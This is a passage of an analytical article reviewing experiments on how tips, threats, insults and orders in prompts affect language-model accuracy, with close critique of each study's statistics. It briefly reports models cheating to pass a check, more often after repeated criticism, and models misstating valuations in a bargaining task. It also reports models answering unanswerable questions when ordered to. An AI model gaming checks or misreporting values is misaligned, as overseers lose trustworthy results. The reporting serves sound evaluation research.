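Extra effort may also help less on questions with one right answer than in writing. When Vaugrante and colleagues asked GPT-4o to think step by step, its average reply grew from 531 to 931 characters, but its accuracy changed by only 0.01%. In Zhou and Ackerman's test, the text written with the effort instruction won 84% of the decided comparisons for essays but only 62% for translations, where the source text determines most of the content. None of these experiments compared an effort instruction with a tip on scored questions,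 so they can't show how much either would add.

### Rewards that change the score

A promised tip has no consequences inside the task. Other experiments have varied rewards that do, but they measured how models behave rather than whether their answers are correct.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models in simulated tasks and varied the reward. The reward was part of the rules in two tasks. For instance, when two models bargained over 100 tokens, a model lost points if it misstated how much it valued them. In four other tasks, the prompt only restated or emphasised a goal the model already had. The study measured how strongly behaviour changed as the reward grew. The averages were 0.250 and 0.181 for rewards built into the rules, and between 0.010 and 0.079 for those that were only stated.

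Zaman and colleagues conclude that stated rewards have no effect unless something in the task depends on them. However, no task had both stated and built-in rewards, so differences between the tasks may explain the result, and they warn against comparing the size of these numbers across tasks. Scores also varied widely between models on the task that averaged 0.079. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 scored 0.203 and 0.187, about as high as the average for one of the built-in rewards, while three of the other four scored below 0.03.

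Larger hypothetical payoffs can make a model's choices less consistent. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of how consistently models choose between options with different payoffs. Removing the hypothetical payment from the prompt lowered GPT's consistency score by only 0.004 on choices about risk. When the researchers multiplied the stakes by 10, 100 and 1,000, the choices of Alibaba's Qwen model became substantially less consistent.

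Another difference is that a tip for a correct answer doesn't change which answer is correct, while a built-in penalty for misstating a value changes which move earns the most points. A model that works out the best move should therefore behave differently when the penalty applies.

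## Tests of threats and insults on scored questions

The Wharton team's threats did not consistently change accuracy. Other researchers have reported larger effects on scored questions, with threats raising scores in some tests and lowering them in others. Most of these researchers tested hostile wording in general, so their prompts often mix threats with insults.

### Two questions out of fifty

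An often-cited result in favour of rudeness comes from *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025), a Pennsylvania State University study. Dobariya and Kumar had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, science and history, along with the answers. They put each question to GPT-4o in five tones, from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?", and ran the test ten times. Accuracy was 80.8% with the very polite prompts, 82.2% with the neutral ones and 84.8% with the very rude ones.

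The 4-point gap between very polite and very rude prompts amounts to two questions out of 50. Its p-value rounded to zero because the scores hardly varied over the ten runs. But the test compared runs of the same 50 questions, so it can only show that the gap would recur on those questions.

The earlier result did not hold when Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the test in February 2026 for a longer paper, also called *Mind Your Tone*. GPT-4o scored 82.6% with the very rude prompts and 82.2% with the very polite ones, a gap of a fifth of a question. The neutral prompts did worst, at 80.4%, significantly below the very polite prompts, which they had significantly beaten in 2025. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two tests, in which case the advice to be rude was out of date within months.

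The retest also covered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which scored 84% with neutral prompts and 92% with very rude ones. Its score for each tone was the same on every run, so the ten runs give no more information than one. The 8-point gain amounts to four more correct answers. Even if no other answer changed, four changes that were each equally likely to raise or lower the score would all go the same way one time in eight. On a larger set of 570 questions, very rude prompts lowered the same model's accuracy by 4 points.

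### A death threat before 570 questions

For the larger set, Dobariya and Kumar took ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. They added flattery and threats to the five original tones, and ran each tone ten times on four models. One of the threats was "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." Another called the model "the worst of all scumbags" and threatened it with death. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the seven tones.

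| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Flattering | Very rude | Threatening | Neutral to threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.0 | 80.8 | 81.2 | 79.3 | −2.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 72.6 | 60.5 | 67.0 | 64.2 | −6.67 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 80.3 | 78.1 | 78.0 | 71.2 | −11.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.0 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 90.7 | +1.32 |

Three models did worse when threatened and one did slightly better. The threatening prompts also contain insults, so these changes are not the effect of the threats alone. The very rude prompts, which insult the model without threatening it, lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 4 points and Flash Lite's by nearly as much.

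The neutral prompt is also a poor control because it has no added sentence. Flattery lowered Flash Lite's score by 10 points, more than the threats did, so hostility can't fully explain that model's drops. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with every kind of added text than with none. It averaged 90.0% with the other five tones, only 0.7 points less than with threats.

For three of the four models, Dobariya and Kumar again calculated significance from the ten runs, which says little about new questions. A rough calculation shows how much the choice of questions matters. Suppose a threat changes whether the model is right on one question in ten, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. The 95% margin on the overall difference is then about

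1.96 × √(0.1 ÷ 570) ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6 points. The changes in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are smaller than that and could depend on which questions the researchers happened to draw. The two large drops could not. Even if the threat affected three questions in ten, the margin would be only 4.5 points. For Flash Lite, whose answers didn't vary between runs, Dobariya and Kumar did compare the results question by question, and the drop remained highly significant.

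They suggest that tone switches a model between modes of reasoning. A threat might make Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more, while GPT-5-nano might classify it as an attempt to break its rules and use its reasoning on safety checks. They call these modes speculative. Their only direct evidence is that Flash Lite's response times varied by up to 40% between tones. The idea is also hard to test in this form, because it can explain a gain in one model and a loss in another equally well.

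### The same questions with a cleaner threat

Two months later, the same researchers published *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026), which removed two of these problems. The test used the same 570 questions and four models, but each tone, including the neutral one, now had one added text of about 20 words. The threat contained no insult. It combined an order to answer instantly with a warning that after a wrong answer "your environment will be wiped and permanently terminated".

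The change from neutral to threatening reversed direction in three of the four models. GPT-4o now gained 0.9 points and GPT-5-nano 0.5, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6. Flash Lite still lost points, but 1.2 instead of 6.7.

The reversal shows that a result for "threats" on one model may not hold for another threat in another prompt, even on the same questions. It doesn't show that the insults or the missing control sentence caused the earlier drops, because the researchers had also changed other things. The system prompt now included an instruction to reason step by step, which probably explains why Flash Lite's neutral score rose from 71% to 88%. The neutral sentence was a request for a single letter, and the threat included a demand for an instant answer, which conflicted with the instruction to reason.

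The new figures also count against the idea that a threat helps by making a model reason more. Kumar and Dobariya switched off hidden reasoning in the Gemini models, so all their reasoning appeared in the replies. The threat made Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies 18% longer but less accurate.

### Insults and the word "banana"

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tested insults without threats on a larger set of 1,446 MMLU questions from six subjects. They compared the "poor creature" sentence from the 50-question test with a very polite sentence and a neutral prompt with nothing added, using GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. They averaged ten runs for each question and calculated the margin of error across questions, so their results generalize better to new questions.

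The very rude prompt rarely helped. In 36 comparisons with the other prompts, it did worse in 27, better in 5 and equally well in 4. Most of the differences were small. Including the comparisons between the polite and neutral prompts, 4 of 54 differences were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. Cai and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons. Some of the published intervals are also not centred on the corresponding differences, so individual entries in the table may be wrong.

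The clearest effect was in Llama 4 Scout. Its accuracy on the three humanities subjects was 1.9 points lower with the insult than with the neutral prompt (interval 0.7 to 3.1). The insult lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy on philosophy questions by 3.1 points, but the very polite sentence lowered it by 2.1, so much of that loss may come from adding any sentence.

Anger may affect accuracy even less than insults do. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), adding angry text written by people to prompts changed factual accuracy by about 0.1%.

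Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, added a single word to the end of each of 900 questions. The word could be polite, mildly insulting, strongly offensive or irrelevant, such as "banana" or "quantum". The irrelevant words served as a control, which the other experiments lacked. Seven models had to answer with a single token, which left no room for reasoning.

The irrelevant words lowered scores more than the mild insults did in six of the seven models, and more than the strongest profanities did, also in six. For example, GPT-5-nano scored 64.7% with no added word, 62.0% with a strong profanity and 60.3% with an irrelevant word.

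The meaning of the word still had some effect. In four of the models, accuracy fell further as the insults got stronger. But when Shimgekar and colleagues let the models answer freely, most of the differences shrank, and only 4 of 35 were significant. That fits the smaller effects in Kumar and Dobariya's second test, where the models could also reason.

### A threat with and without an order

A threat often comes with an instruction, as in "answer this or I'll shut you down". *The Compliance Trap* (Rahul Kumar, 2026) tested the threat and the instruction separately. Kumar is an independent researcher, not the Kumar of the Pennsylvania State studies. He gave 11 models 291 tasks. Of these, 133 tested whether the model could recognise an unanswerable question, 33 tested whether it would ask about an ambiguous one, and 125 tested whether it could find mistakes in a draft solution. Each model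 did every task three times per condition.

The first prompt, the baseline, contained only the task. The second added a threat to the model's existence or goals, such as shutdown or replacement. The third combined the threat with an order placed after the task. The fourth kept the order but replaced the threat with a harmless message of similar length. For unanswerable questions, the order was to answer everything and "not refuse". For draft solutions, it was a statement that the draft was correct.

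The threat alone changed accuracy by less than 3 percentage points in every model. For most models, the threat prompt also asked for written reasoning, so Kumar compared it with a threat-free prompt that asked for the same thing in different words. The threat and the order together significantly lowered accuracy in eight models, by 12 to 30 points. The table compares that loss with the loss from the order alone, in percentage points. A minus sign means accuracy rose.

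| Model | Threat and order | Order only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.2 | 9.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 20.8 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.2 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2 | 26.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-80B | 13.6 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.9 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −1.0 | 3.4 |

The order lowered scores even without a threat. Adding the threat lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by another 21 points and caused moderate further drops for DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. It reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss by 11 points. Kumar suggests that the threat may have made Gemini more resistant to the order, but did not test this. The two columns come from separate rounds of testing, each with its own baseline, and chance could produce a gap of about 6 points between them. The threat's effect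 on Grok, Qwen and GPT-5.4 is therefore unclear.

A simpler explanation for the losses than Kumar's "cognitive collapse" is that the models obeyed the order not to decline questions, even when declining was the correct response. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell from 100% to 16%, while its accuracy on the answerable ones in the same group rose by about a point.

The study's sole author also created the benchmark, and each of the three kinds of task tests a behaviour that the order forbids. The results show little about how a threat affects ordinary questions, but they suggest that "answer or else" is a bad prompt when the question may have no answer, mainly because of the order to answer.

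A threat might also change how a model reaches a result. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment on cheating. The three models that cheated did so 68% of the time without pressure and 67% under a shutdown threat. Repeated failure and criticism raised the rate to 86%, but the researchers chose this comparison after seeing their main results and did not correct for multiple tests. If the increase holds up, berating a model until its work passes a check may lead it to cheat more rather than improve the work.

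### What rose by 1,336%

*Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (Samancioglu, July 2025) reported the largest figure in favour of threats: "performance enhancements" of up to 1,336%, based on 3,390 replies from Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini.

That number is the increase in markers of formal language when Claude evaluated government policy. The paper's eleven measures include the reply's length, vocabulary, reading difficulty and similarity to other texts in the field, but none of them measures whether an answer is correct.

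The paper also defines the percentage in two ways, and neither kind of increase would make the policy analysis any better. By one formula, 1,336% means the formal markers became about 14 times as frequent, which is easy to achieve if the baseline reply had hardly any. By the other, it means a rise of 13 standard deviations.

The figure is also the largest of a great many. With three models, ten kinds of task, five threats and eleven measures, the design allows

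3 × 10 × 5 × 11 = 1,650

comparisons. Samancioglu does not state how many the analysis included. The average number of replies per condition implies that some combinations were missing, but there were probably still more than a thousand comparisons. The paper does correct its p-values for this, and the 1,336% result remains significant. The correction makes it less likely that the change is pure chance, but the largest of a thousand differences will still tend to overstate the true effect.

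Few of the threats would count as threats in ordinary speech, and none mentions shutting down or harming the model. In one, people will suffer if the analysis is inadequate; in another, senior leadership requires it; in another, the deadline is urgent. The prompt behind the 1,336% figure described Claude as a senior expert whose professional reputation depended on the analysis. It also asked for "the thoroughness expected of your expertise level", which the baseline prompt did not. Zhou and Ackerman found that an effort instruction like this one can improve writing without any threat.

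One of the paper's own examples shows that a reply can score higher on these measures by being longer. The baseline prompt asks for a Python function to sort a list of integers, and the reply is two lines long. The other prompt adds that the model is a senior engineer and that failure could have serious consequences. The reply is 14 times as long, with input checks, error messages and tests, and the paper counts this as a 1,302% improvement. Some of the additions could be useful in a large system, but both versions sort the list with the same built-in function.
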